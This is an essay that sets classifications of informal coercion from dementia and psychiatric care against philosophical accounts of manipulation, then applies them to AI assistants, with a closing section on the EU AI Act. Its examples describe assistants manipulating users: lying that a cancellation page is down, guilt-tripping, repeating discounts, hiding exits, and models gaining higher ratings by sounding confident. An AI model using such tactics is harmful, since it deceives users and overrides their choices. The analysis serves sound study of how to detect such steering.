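# Soft coercion by AI assistants and agents: a classification drawn from care research, and how to detect it

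## Informal restraint and informal coercion in care

Soft coercion is getting a reluctant person to comply without physical force or legal compulsion. A carer who has to wash a frightened man may show him a photograph, tell him a small lie, plead with him, promise him coffee afterwards, or warn him that he will spend the afternoon in his room if he refuses. Researchers on dementia care and psychiatry have classified these practices, partly to understand them and partly because carers disagree about which are acceptable.

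AI systems that talk with people, or act for them, can use most of the same means. They can change the subject, shade the truth, plead, offer and warn, and their makers can design a screen so that one answer is easier to give than another. Very little published work makes this connection. In the clearest case, Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, asked whether a care robot should use the tricks of human carers. Going beyond dementia-care robots requires combining research on care with research on AI, and care research has its own terms. In nursing-home research, informal restraint means staff actions without physical or legal force that limit a resident's movement or preferences against the resident's will. In psychiatry, informal coercion means pressure outside the legal procedures for compulsion that makes a patient accept treatment or rules. Both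 fields use these terms loosely. Many philosophers reserve "coercion" for a narrower class of acts, chiefly threats, and would not apply it to a photograph at bath time.

### Five forms in Norwegian nursing homes

Around 80 percent of people in Norwegian nursing homes have a cognitive impairment (Jacobsen, Mekki and colleagues, 2017, *A mixed method study of an education intervention*), and staff deal with refusals of washing, food or medicine as part of their daily work. Since 2009 the law has let staff override a refusal only as a last resort. *Exploring use of coercion in the Norwegian ambulance service* (Thorvaldsen, Husum and Sollid, 2023) lists the conditions. The patient must lack the competence to consent, and staff must first have tried to win the patient's confidence. The care must also be necessary, there must be a threat of significant harm without it, and the measure must be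 proportionate. These conditions plainly apply to belts and locked rooms, but it is less clear whether they apply to much of what staff do all day.

Christine Øye and Frode Jacobsen studied this less visible part in *Informal use of restraint in nursing homes* (2020), using ethnography from four Norwegian homes. Researchers spent long stretches on the wards, watching the work and talking with the people doing it. The paper distinguishes five forms of informal restraint and a further group of practices between informal and formal restraint.

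Diversion of attention looks the gentlest of the five forms. Cox and colleagues, who summarise the study, give the example of staff showing photographs to a person with dementia during a wash they might otherwise protest against. White lies affirm the world as the resident perceives it. *Care That Matters*, a more recent study of dementia care, records a typical one. A resident who had dressed to go out asked for her husband, and the carer answered that he was at the cottage with their son, though her husband had died years before. The study treats this as a way of calming the resident; specialists speak of therapeutic lying when the lie serves the person who hears it. Persuasion and interpersonal pressure are a single form in the Norwegian scheme. Home-care workers in Norway colloquially call much of it *lirke og lure*, which *Blurred lines* translates as "sweet-talking and coaxing". The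 coaxing can go on for a long time before the patient gives in.

Offers reward the resident for going along with a request. In *Voluntary in quotation marks* (Potthoff, Gather and colleagues, 2022), a German psychiatric patient describes the offer of a packet of tobacco for taking part in occupational therapy. Threats attach a penalty to refusal. In the nursing homes, the penalty could be as small as having to go back to one's room, though this may matter more to someone who lives in an institution and spends the day in its common room.

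The additional group is grey-zone restraint. For example, staff seat a resident in a chair so deep and low that the resident cannot get up unaided, which makes wandering and injury less likely. They don't tie the resident down or say anything the resident could refuse. Such practices seem easy to overlook. A participant in *Interdisciplinary Perspectives on Restraint Use in Aged Care* recalled facilities that denied using any physical restraint, but where visitors found chairs pushed tight under tables and locked doors to the garden. Others mentioned call bells out of reach and meal trays left across a chair long after the meal. Several thought that staff mostly did this without meaning to restrain anyone.

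Sources use the term "grey-zone" differently. ARIIA's *Restrictive practices*, a guidance page from an Australian aged-care research body, applies it to all informal restraint, on the ground that no clear legislation covers it. The narrower sense is more useful because the low chair works differently from the other five. It works whatever the resident thinks, while a lie or an offer acts on what the resident thinks or wants.

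Øye and Jacobsen trace these practices to the institution's architecture, its collective routines and the policy under which it runs. A door that opens onto a busy road, for instance, could give staff a reason to keep a restless resident seated. If breakfast ends at the same hour for everyone, staff may have to coax a slow riser out of bed. Rules against belts may lead staff to use deep chairs instead. *Routinized violence*, a study of long-term care workers, describes a case that involves both routine and policy. A nurse found a resident strapped into a wheelchair, asked why, and was told that staff had always done it this way. By her account, she objected because her licence was at stake.

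An earlier comparison by the Norwegian group, *Do organisational constraints explain the use of restraint?* (Øye, Jacobsen and Mekki, 2017), followed three homes over ten months and had similar findings. The most common restraint was interactional, meaning that staff restrained residents through how they dealt with them rather than with devices, drugs, surveillance or locked doors. Its use was associated with agitation, aggression and wandering in individual residents, and also with the mix of residents on the ward, the staff culture and the number of staff on duty. Three homes are too few to say how much each factor contributes. Staff in another Norwegian study, *How to avoid and prevent coercion in nursing homes*, similarly said that whether they could use alternatives depended on resources, organisation and competence.

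Informal restraint and coercion are hard to count. Jacobsen and colleagues worked on a trial in 24 homes, half of which received a two-day seminar and six months of coaching on alternatives to restraint. Recorded restraint fell in both groups and, if anything, fell more in the homes that had not yet had the training. One possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that the training taught staff to recognise more things as restraint. An employee who had always seen a bedrail as protection now saw it differently. If that explanation is right, a count of restraint partly measures what staff have learned to notice, and the problem must be worse for white lies than for bedrails.

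### The psychiatric ladder and its gaps

Psychiatrists studied how patients are pressed to accept treatment, mostly medication. In 2008, George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum proposed the scheme that most later researchers use, a ladder of five treatment pressures: persuasion, interpersonal leverage, inducements, threats and compulsion. As Potthoff and colleagues define them, persuasion works through rational argument, while interpersonal leverage uses the emotional bond between two people, so that a patient who refuses loses some of the other's warmth or approval. An inducement is a conditional proposal that makes the patient better off for accepting, and a threat is one that makes the patient worse off for refusing. Compulsion is treatment under legal powers. Szmukler and Appelbaum preferred the neutral term "treatment pressures" because they thought only the upper end of the ladder needs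 to involve coercion.

"Better off" and "worse off" need a baseline. Hotzy and Jaeger (2016), in *Clinical Relevance of Informal Coercion in Psychiatric Treatment*, use what the patient is already entitled to. Something beyond standard care can serve as an offer, while withholding a basic right or a standard good is a threat.

*Persuasion or coercion?* (Valenti and Giacco, 2022) reproduces a set of cases in which a clinician uses all four informal rungs on one patient. She is thirty, has bipolar disorder and stays well when she takes her medication, but she has stopped taking it. The clinician first tries persuasion, explaining the evidence for the drug and pointing to her own pattern of relapse. Then he appeals to their long acquaintance, saying that he has always been there for her and would not advise anything against her interests. When this fails, he offers her a lift, provided she is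 reasonably well, to a sale of children's clothes where she wants to buy something for her daughters. Finally he explains that her next visit with her daughters may not go ahead if she still refuses treatment, and that he must inform social services. The offer of a lift suggests that an inducement can work without anyone stating the condition, because the clinician leaves it unclear whether she has to take the medication to get the lift, and she assumes that she does.

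Valenti and Giacco reanalysed 36 group discussions of such cases among 227 mental health professionals in nine countries. The participants did not agree that every level of pressure counted as informal coercion. The researchers concluded from their arguments that influence becomes coercive when it uses leverage, is conditional, or serves a plan chosen by the professional rather than the patient. Even persuasion was less innocent than its definition suggests. One psychiatrist described recommending a drug with both antipsychotic and antidepressant effects to a patient who recognised only his depression. The psychiatrist stressed the antidepressant effect, perhaps without saying anything false.

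Charles Lidz and colleagues had drawn up a longer list from their research on psychiatric admissions in the 1990s. It has nine grades: persuasion, inducement, threats, show of force, physical force, legal force, asking for the patient's own preference about admission or discharge, giving orders, and deception. The ranking is odd as a scale of severity, because asking for the patient's preference ranks above legal force. But it includes giving orders and deception, which the later ladder leaves out.

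*Different forms of informal coercion in psychiatry* (Pelto-Piri, Kjellin and colleagues, 2019) reports discussions in Sweden with four groups of five staff, made up of doctors, nurses and social workers. The researchers presented Szmukler and Appelbaum's scheme at the start, so staff predictably gave examples of persuasion, leverage, inducements and threats. The examples that did not fit the scheme are more informative, and the researchers sorted them into three further forms. The first was cheating. One participant who wanted to call covert medication unacceptable admitted to having hidden a tablet in a sandwich. The second was a disciplinary style, such as saving no food for a patient who came late to dinner, or keeping a patient who smelled bad out of the dining room. The third was an appeal to rules and routines. Patients were not free to drink coffee, smoke or dress as they liked, whether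 they had come in voluntarily or under compulsion. Participants also described pressure from outside the clinic, such as relatives threatening to break off contact.

Twenty people in one country cannot show how common these additions are, and not everybody thinks they are additions. Potthoff and colleagues interviewed fourteen German patients, who also described house rules, but concluded that staff enforced these rules with the same four means, aiming for good behaviour instead of treatment. This is convincing for some cases. One patient could leave a closed ward only after earning points for getting up on time and cleaning, which is clearly an inducement. It is less convincing for the flat statement that nobody smokes outside the set hours. A staff member who says this makes no proposal, gives no argument and doesn't appeal to a relationship with the patient, so the patient has nobody to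 argue with.

The table sets the schemes side by side. The matches are approximate, since their makers drew the lines for different purposes.

| Means | Øye and Jacobsen | Szmukler and Appelbaum | Lidz and colleagues | Pelto-Piri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Diversion of attention | – | – | – |
| Deceit | White lies | – | Deception | Cheating |
| Argument | Persuasion and interpersonal pressure | Persuasion | Persuasion | Persuasion |
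| Emotional bond | Persuasion and interpersonal pressure | Interpersonal leverage | – | Interpersonal leverage |
| Benefit on condition | Offers | Inducements | Inducement | Inducements |
| Penalty on condition | Threats | Threats | Threats | Threats |
| Orders and rules | – | – | Giving orders | Disciplinary style; appeal to rules |
| Physical surroundings | Grey-zone restraint | – | – | – |
| Force or law | Outside the scheme | Compulsion | Show of force; physical force; legal force | Outside the scheme |

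Argument, offers and threats appear in every column of the table. Distraction and the arrangement of the room appear only in the nursing-home column, probably because the patients differ. Psychiatrists were mostly thinking of someone whose agreement counts, legally and practically, so they listed ways of obtaining it. A person with advanced dementia may have no considered decision to influence, and staff work around them. The contrast is not absolute. *Strategies to promote treatment compliance*, a study of how relatives get people with serious mental illness to accept treatment, found the familiar pressures but also two other approaches, which were leaving the person no choice and changing the social or legal situation in which the person decides. The newest review, *Informal Coercion Experienced by Adolescents in Mental Health Care* (Överlund and Lantta, 2026), found that silencing and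 exclusion were among the main forms in twelve studies of young patients. Staff made decisions without the adolescent or disregarded what the adolescent said. No column of the table covers this, and people who collect examples of things staff do will tend to miss it because it is a failure to do something.

### When the same act is care and when it is control

To decide which of these means a carer may use, many writers on nursing turn to care ethics, a tradition that goes back to the work of the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the political theorist Joan Tronto in the 1980s and 1990s. Care ethicists start from people's dependence on one another, whereas much moral theory starts from independent adults and asks what they may demand of one another. Everyone depends on others at the start of life, and many people do again at the end, so somebody has to notice what they need and see that they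 get it. On this view, what a carer ought to do depends more on the person's needs and their relationship with the carer than on a general rule about lying or persuading. Tronto also held that care is incomplete until the carer has paid attention to how the person receives it.

Dependence gives the carer power, and care ethicists treat this as important. *Participation in Post Incident Reviews after Restraint in Mental Health Services*, a thesis on conversations between staff and patients after a restraint, describes practice in line with care ethics as acknowledging both the vulnerability of those involved and the imbalance of power and dependence between them.

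On this view, an outward description of an act is not enough to tell whether it was care. Norwegian home nurses in *Autonomy conquers all* said that they respected refusals, but that they sometimes washed patients by force when they had soiled themselves and refused help, because leaving them in that state would be wrong. A patient in the study by Potthoff and colleagues remembered three or four people looking at her in a friendly way and saying that she seemed agitated and had better go home and see a doctor, which she did. She called this both pressure and a caring attitude, and contrasted it with being told to stop something "or we'll discharge you". The difference for her was whether she felt that the people wished her well.

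If a good relationship turns pressure into care, it also gives the carer a means of interpersonal leverage, and the care literature does not quite resolve this difficulty. A Swedish clinician told Pelto-Piri and colleagues about saying to suicidal patients, "I'd be really sad if you took your own life", and recognised both the therapeutic relationship and an element of blackmail in it. The words may have been sincere and may have kept someone alive, but the clinician saw that they worked through guilt and thought they would not work for long. So the patient's trust cannot be the whole test, and neither can the carer's report of the patient's feelings. The home nurses said that their patients were grateful afterwards. On Tronto's account, the patient's response is the right thing to look at, but this evidence came from the nurses rather than the patients.

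### The lesser evil and the rights objection

Most staff who defend informal pressure compare it with something worse. For example, a patient who agrees to a tablet after an hour of coaxing does not need an injection under restraint. Hotzy and Jaeger, who reviewed 21 publications from 15 studies, found a widespread view among professionals that informal pressure keeps patients on their treatment, prevents relapse and so avoids formal coercion. Between a third and two thirds of patients also viewed it positively. In the surveys, 29 to 59 percent of patients had experienced such pressure, most often over housing or in dealings with the courts.

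The evidence for the comparison is nevertheless thin. Every study in the review was cross-sectional, and none tested by experiment whether informal pressure reduces force or improves health. Even if it does, it may damage the relationship on which later treatment depends. One patient whom Potthoff and colleagues interviewed had learned on a locked ward to "tell the doctors what they want to hear", and some of the adolescents in Överlund and Lantta's review hid how they really were, although others saw firm pressure as support. The lesser-evil argument also fits only part of the practice. *Perceived determinants of the use of coercion* reports at least two approaches among the staff interviewed in child and adolescent psychiatry. Some raised the pressure step by step and stopped at the least that sufficed, as the argument recommends. Others kept up the same persuasion until the patient's resistance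 wore down.

The human rights objection to informal coercion rests on Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which protects a person's legal capacity whatever their impairment. Valenti and Giacco explain that it obliges states to respect the person's will and preferences. Staff who steer around a refusal have not respected it, however kindly they do it. Informal coercion, such as a white lie, also lacks the safeguards of a formal decision on restraint, which has to meet conditions, leaves a record and can be challenged. The home nurses in *Autonomy conquers all* obtained signatures from people with dementia for door alarms and for moves to a nursing home that the same people would later resist, and they seldom documented such things as forced care. The home-care staff in *Blurred lines* knew little about their legal right to make a formal decision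 on coercion, so at least some of their coaxing took the place of a procedure they hardly knew they had.

The law does not make the line easy to draw. Norwegian staff must try to build confidence before they restrain anyone, and the photograph at bath time could count as building confidence. ARIIA lists distraction, persuasion and threats as informal restraint, but on the same page exempts redirecting a person and warning about harm. An observer could not tell redirecting from distracting by sight alone. The difference must lie in whether the resident opposes what follows and whether the staff member would have accepted a refusal. Øye and Jacobsen ask in their subtitle whether informal restraint threatens human rights or is necessary care that preserves dignity. The evidence above suggests that both can occur on the same ward in a single morning.

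### Terms for AI systems

Applying these categories to software requires terms for the parties involved. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. An assistant is a product that uses a language model to converse with people, called users, and help with their requests. An agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as buying, booking or sending messages. The operator is the business that deploys the system and gives it standing instructions, which the user often cannot see. For instance, a phone company might instruct its assistant to offer a discount to every customer who asks to cancel. The operator is a little like a nursing home's management, which sets routines that residents encounter only through the staff on shift.

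## When steering counts as manipulation

Steering is any influence by an AI system that moves a user toward a particular belief or action, and much of it is harmless. For example, a phone company's assistant steers customers when it offers a discount to everyone who asks to cancel, but the discount may be exactly what a customer hoped for. If the assistant pretends that the cancellation page is broken, most people would call it manipulation. Philosophers would mostly agree, but they disagree about what makes it manipulation, so they judge less obvious cases differently.

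It is hard to say when steering counts as manipulation, partly because people use the word for such different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised in March 2026) starts with the case of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has run out of arguments. He can charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag her, lead her to doubt her own judgement, or let her know that he will sulk. Exaggeration works only while Tonya misunderstands what is going on, whereas nagging works even though she understands it.

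Most philosophers place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons to consider, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. But not everything in between is manipulation. For example, someone who dresses up for a job interview may influence the interviewer without arguing or threatening, but this is hardly manipulation.

### Five accounts of manipulation

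Manipulation is commonly defined as influence that bypasses reason, but this definition is too narrow or too broad, depending on how it is read. Taken literally, it fits subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it, where a hidden message makes someone buy a drink without any deliberation. But it misses everything on Irving's list, because Tonya still deliberates when she feels guilty or tired of his nagging. If "bypassing reason" means any influence that isn't rational argument, the definition covers too much. Graphic pictures of smoking damage to the lungs give many smokers no new information, yet few people think the pictures manipulate them. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the example of testimony. People accept much of what a trusted source tells them without reasoning it through, and usually nothing is wrong with that.

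Some philosophers therefore say that manipulation undermines reason rather than bypassing it. In Massimo Renzo's version, manipulators exploit a person's ability to respond to reasons and make the person respond badly. This describes skilled manipulation better, but it leaves open which reasons count. A patient may have a medical reason to take a drug and a personal reason to refuse it, and an influence that obscures one reason may draw attention to the other.

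The trickery account describes more exactly what goes wrong. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation. Attention falls short if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice, so the account can cover distraction as well as lying. Its best example is Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and unjustified jealousy.

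Supporters of the account disagree about whose standards determine what counts as a mistake. Suppose a carer sincerely but wrongly believes that a resident will get an infection unless she washes today, and frightens her by saying so. The carer has not manipulated her if manipulation means inducing what the influencer regards as a mistake, but may have if it means inducing what is in fact a mistake. The first definition is hard to apply to a language model, because we would need to establish what the model "regards" as false.

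Nagging is the obvious counterexample to the trickery account, because a teenager who nags for a new phone tricks nobody. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle (2020) answered that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts against their own better judgement (akrasia). On his account, giving in is therefore also a mistake, and manipulation in general is an attempt to get someone to make one. This seems right about a dieter whose friends wear him down, but less right about a parent who buys the phone for a quiet evening and, on reflection, thinks it was worth it. Noggle and the philosopher Shlomo Cohen have since debated the account in a special issue of the Journal of Practical Ethics.

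In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) defined manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is hidden if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become so. Deception is a special case, since planting a false belief is one way to influence someone covertly. The definition fits personalised advertising well. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported that internal Facebook documents described detecting when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements, but a teenager who saw an advertisement targeted this way would have had little chance of knowing why it appeared at that moment.

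The counterexamples are influences that work even though people notice them. An estate agent bakes cookies before a viewing, and the buyers know why the house smells of them. A "roach motel", in web design, is a service that is easy to join and tiring to leave, and customers are often fully aware of what makes leaving tiring. Susser and colleagues answer a related objection, about open guilt-tripping, by saying that the guilt-tripper has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed, and that once the target knows, the influence is one more thing to take into account. This is a good answer when the target shrugs off the guilt trip, but it doesn't cover people who see through one and give in anyway.

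Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, exposing it ends it, so the remedy seems to be more alert users instead of better-behaved businesses. On this view, a company could put a notice above the chat window saying that the assistant will try to keep customers, and nothing the assistant then tried would count as manipulation.

The pressure account starts from the cases that the hidden-influence account misses. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient does not take a drug. The patient is not convinced but takes it to keep on good terms. The psychiatrists call this interpersonal leverage. Few defenders of the account think that all manipulation is pressure, since Iago manipulates Othello with very little of it. Nor does all pressure seem manipulative. Someone who keeps offering sound arguments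 after being asked to stop is overbearing but not manipulative. Joel Rudinow's 1978 proposal deals with some of this by counting pressure as manipulation only if it plays on a weakness that the manipulator supposes will make the target unable to resist.

Klenk defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective and whose means were not chosen to reveal reasons to the other person. The manipulator need not want to deceive anyone, but is indifferent to whether the method shows the person good reasons. Klenk's possible example is a digital health assistant that looks through a user's recent purchases and writes that the user should be ashamed of ordering a particular meal. If the system wrote this only because shame would make the user eat less, the indifference account counts it as manipulation, regardless of whether the user notices or the meal was shameful.

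This breadth is also the account's weakness. The job applicant chose the suit because suits work, so the definition, read literally, implies that the applicant manipulates the interviewer. In a more serious version of the problem, which Klenk acknowledges, generative AI might be manipulative by nature because a system that predicts text doesn't aim to reveal reasons to anyone. A definition that classified everything a chatbot writes as manipulation couldn't be used to tell good chatbots from bad ones.

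After so many counterexamples, some philosophers have given up on a single definition. Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, none of them necessary, that can make an influence more or less like operating a machine. Anne Barnhill argues that in applied ethics it is often better to identify the particular feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that kind of influence is objectionable. The care categories suit Barnhill's approach, because we can call what someone did a "white lie" or a "threat" without first deciding whether it was manipulation.

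### Nudging and coercion

A nudge changes how options are presented so that people are more likely to choose one, without forbidding the others. Whether a nudge is manipulative depends on how it works. Susser and colleagues don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, because it is visible and helps people think. They find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers by putting healthy food at eye level, because this works through a bias that customers don't notice, but they add that the benefit may justify it.

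Defenders of nudging reply that something has to go at eye level. Likewise, a surgeon has to choose whether to give a patient the 90 percent survival rate or the 10 percent death rate, or which to give first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but this does not entitle Jones to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. An assistant's designers also have to list options in some order, but that does not justify picking the order that exploits the user most effectively.

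Allen Wood defines coercion as reducing a person's acceptable choices to one. The person then takes that option rationally, with full understanding of the situation, so coercion, unlike manipulation, leaves the ability to decide intact. Other definitions are similar. Kiener's *Coercion* describes it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion excludes mere disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling by stipulation.

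Mental health professionals draw the line in many different places. Valenti and Giacco reanalysed focus groups from nine countries, in which one case concerned a man of forty with schizophrenia who lives alone, neglects himself and refuses medication. His clinician promises to support an application for money for a television if he engages more with treatment. Later, when the landlord wants to evict him, the clinician says the team will help only if he takes medication or regularly attends a drop-in centre.

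Participants disagreed about whether persuasion, interpersonal leverage and inducements were coercive. They even disagreed about threats, which the literature treats as plainly coercive. An Italian psychiatrist said that telling a mother she might not see her daughter could be a threat but was also an assessment of reality. Others said they were only stating facts or consequences. A Canadian nurse challenged this defence by pointing out that staff who warn a patient of eviction are working to keep the patient housed, so they are threatening something they will not carry through. If that is right, the warning is partly a deception, and the trickery account applies to it after all.

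They disagreed about interpersonal leverage for a different reason. A Mexican psychiatrist accepted handling a patient's emotions if it served the patient's well-being and not the clinician's benefit. An Italian colleague thought that using a patient's trust to change the patient's mind was coercion. The Mexican psychiatrist was judging the purpose and the Italian was judging the method, so more facts about a case might not have led them to agree.

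The researchers found that wording mattered too. Some participants described good persuasion as laying out several possibilities, and coercive persuasion as reducing them to two, one of which the professional had already chosen. "If you take the medication, I will help you" is a conditional, which leaves open that help may come anyway, while "I will help you if and only if you take it" is a biconditional, which rules that out. Because a professional can attach the second kind of condition to any influence, even persuasion, Valenti and Giacco questioned the common view that stronger influences just need more justification. The groups met in 2014 and included no patients, so the study shows how staff classified these pressures, not how patients experienced them.

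### Four tests for AI systems

Most definitions of manipulation assume that the manipulator has a mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines how far the concept still applies when a system steers people in ways its designers never intended. It considers four properties that a definition could use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. One way to find incentives is to draw a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for the system's decisions, relevant facts about the world and the quantity that training maximises. If a path leads from a decision through the user's state of mind to that quantity, the system has an incentive to change it. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over months can increase engagement by making its users'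 tastes more predictable. A language model that learns from human ratings can get higher ratings by sounding authoritative, since raters may approve of a confident answer that is wrong.

An incentive to manipulate does not prove manipulation, because training may never lead the system to act on it. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, because a model can pick up manipulative ways of talking from novels and internet arguments in its training data.

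Carroll and colleagues define intent without making any claim about what a machine experiences. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They also discuss a stricter definition, modelled on criminal law, with four conditions: the system had alternatives, it can observe when the result occurs, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and it benefits from the result. Foresight is hard to establish in a language model because we can't inspect its model of the world. Observing how the system adapts may be easier. If a phone company's assistant switched to flattery when guilt stopped keeping customers, this would suggest that it had been using guilt to keep them. Leaving intent out of the definition of manipulation also creates a problem, because a system that tried a manipulative message once, at random,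 would then count as a manipulator.

Covertness, the third property, is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. On their view, a person who is aware of an influence has been persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. This account of coercion is too broad. A customer who gives up on cancelling after six screens of questions knows what is happening and does not assent to it, but could acceptably have continued to the next screen, so this is not coercion under Wood's definition. Covertness is also difficult to measure, because people may misunderstand the system they are using, and asking whether it influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

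Establishing harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For a social media feed, the right comparison isn't obvious. It could be posts in chronological order, a competitor's feed, or no feed at all, and people's views change even without a feed. Counting every intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not, would avoid the comparison, but it would also make a tutoring program manipulative for ordering maths exercises so that students learn more. Harm can also lie in how someone reached a decision, even if the decision turned out well, and a single measurement may not capture both this harm and harm from the outcome.

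The question of intent is the hardest of the four. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and it seems right to call this manipulative even though Joan never consciously means to cause guilt. If Baron and Manne are right, people can manipulate without consciously planning to, and it is hard to see why the lack of a conscious plan should rule out manipulation by a machine.

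The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several positions on systems that lack human intentions. One could drop the requirement of intent, keep it and say that such systems never manipulate, say that they manipulate only in a looser sense, or hold the designer responsible for not taking enough care to prevent manipulation. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a blog post in a series on online manipulation, focuses instead on whether the influence is accidental. YouTube's recommender maximises engagement, so its effect on how long people watch is not accidental, even if no engineer chose any particular video to produce it.

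Automated testing of web pages shows why this reading is attractive. A shop owner lets software try out many designs and keep whichever sells most. The winning design may contain a false countdown or a confusing button that the owner never asked for and perhaps has never seen. The customer is no better off than if someone had planned it. Asking what function the design serves seems more useful here than asking what anyone intended, and whether we call this "manipulation" or "something like manipulation" matters less.

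A functional test still needs evidence, and the text of a message may not supply it. "You promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder. Klenk suggests comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if it had aimed to reveal reasons to that user. A discrepancy would indicate indifference. The comparison requires a good idea of what the better message would be, but for a cancellation request, that message may simply give the steps for cancelling, the date service ends, and any fee.

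### The care forms under each account

The table applies the five accounts to the Norwegian nursing-home forms and to grey-zone restraint. Persuasion and interpersonal pressure have separate rows because they get opposite results. In every example, an assistant's user wants to cancel a subscription. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions, since the philosophers did not apply their accounts to the nursing-home scheme.

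| Care form and AI example | Undermines reason | Trickery | Hidden influence | Pressure | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion: changing the subject to a new feature | If the user loses the thread | If the feature matters less to the choice | If the user misses the purpose | No | If chosen only because it works |
| White lie: saying the cancellation page is down | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
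| Persuasion: giving accurate reasons to stay | No | No | No | No | No, if chosen to inform |
| Interpersonal pressure: "I'll be lonely without you" | If guilt clouds the decision | If the guilt is unwarranted | Not if the appeal is obvious | Yes | If chosen only because it works |
| Offer: a discount for staying | No | If the terms mislead | If the condition is concealed | If it plays on a weakness | If its value to the user plays no part |
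| Open threat: "cancel and we delete your photos today" | No | Only if it is a bluff | No | Beyond it: coercion, if no acceptable option remains | Doubtful, since it states a real reason |
| Grey-zone restraint: automatic renewal with a buried exit | If it relies on inertia | If the user concludes there is no exit | If the user doesn't notice | If leaving is exhausting | If chosen only because it retains users |

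White lies count as manipulation on every account except the pressure account, although they look milder than threats. An open and serious threat hardly counts on any of them. The user understands the threat, reasons correctly about it and complies, which is why Wood calls it coercion. Such a threat may well be worse than a white lie, but it is a different wrong. Small threats are less clear. Irving's threat to sulk counts as manipulation on the pressure account because it leaves Tonya an acceptable choice.

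Grey-zone restraint fits the accounts least well, since a low chair keeps a resident seated whatever the resident thinks. The nearest case in the philosophical literature is Rudinow's malingerer, who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and convinces a police officer that he is suicidal. The psychiatrist is not fooled, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him at the officer's request. The malingerer has tampered with the officer's beliefs and with the psychiatrist's situation. Some writers call both manipulation, while Claudia Mills reserves the word for a subset of influences on a person's inner reasons and feelings. On Mills's usage, an assistant that has no function for cancelling would not be manipulating anyone, even if this stopped customers from leaving.

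Many of the other verdicts depend on a condition, and a transcript alone often won show whether it is met. It helps to know whose interest the steering serves. Photographs at bath time serve the resident if the wash is necessary, while mentioning a new feature when a user is cancelling probably serves the company. Barnhill defines manipulation partly by interest, as making people fall short of ideals in ways that are typically not in their self-interest. But steering someone for their own good can still be manipulation. If Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, Irving may be justified in manipulating her into keeping her resolution, though it would be better to find another way. Interest seems to affect whether manipulation is excusable more than whether it took place.

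It also matters whether the person would endorse the method if someone explained it. A user who asked a fitness app to be harsh has agreed to some shaming. If a user asks for help leaving a service and the assistant changes the subject, the user has not agreed to that. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. The later answer is less reliable than it looks, because a system good enough at influence could also change how people feel about being influenced. Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to give a usable answer to either question, so carers have to rely on what the person used to want.

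Many of the remaining cases depend on how easily the user can refuse. A subscription that renews automatically relies on inertia, but it doesn't trap users who can cancel with one click. If the cancellation process is long, the subscription also exploits fatigue. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such deliberate obstacles "sludge". An assistant that mentions a discount once and drops it after a "no" is making an offer, but repeating the discount after every refusal is closer to nagging. Whether withholding a benefit is a missed offer or a threat is a separate problem, which depends on what the user was already entitled to.

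### What the law and developers' rules prohibit

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if three conditions are met. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm to them or to others, or be reasonably likely to do so. A second clause prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same threshold of harm.

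The law draws on several philosophical accounts. "Subliminal" suggests bypassing reason, and "deceptive" suggests trickery. The Act's preamble explains that a provider need not have intended the harm, even though the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. The preamble also protects lawful medical practices, such as psychological treatment with explicit consent, and says that common and legitimate commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects the person's autonomy. Under the guidelines, significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and assessing it involves considering its severity, its cumulative effects, and how vulnerable the affected people are.

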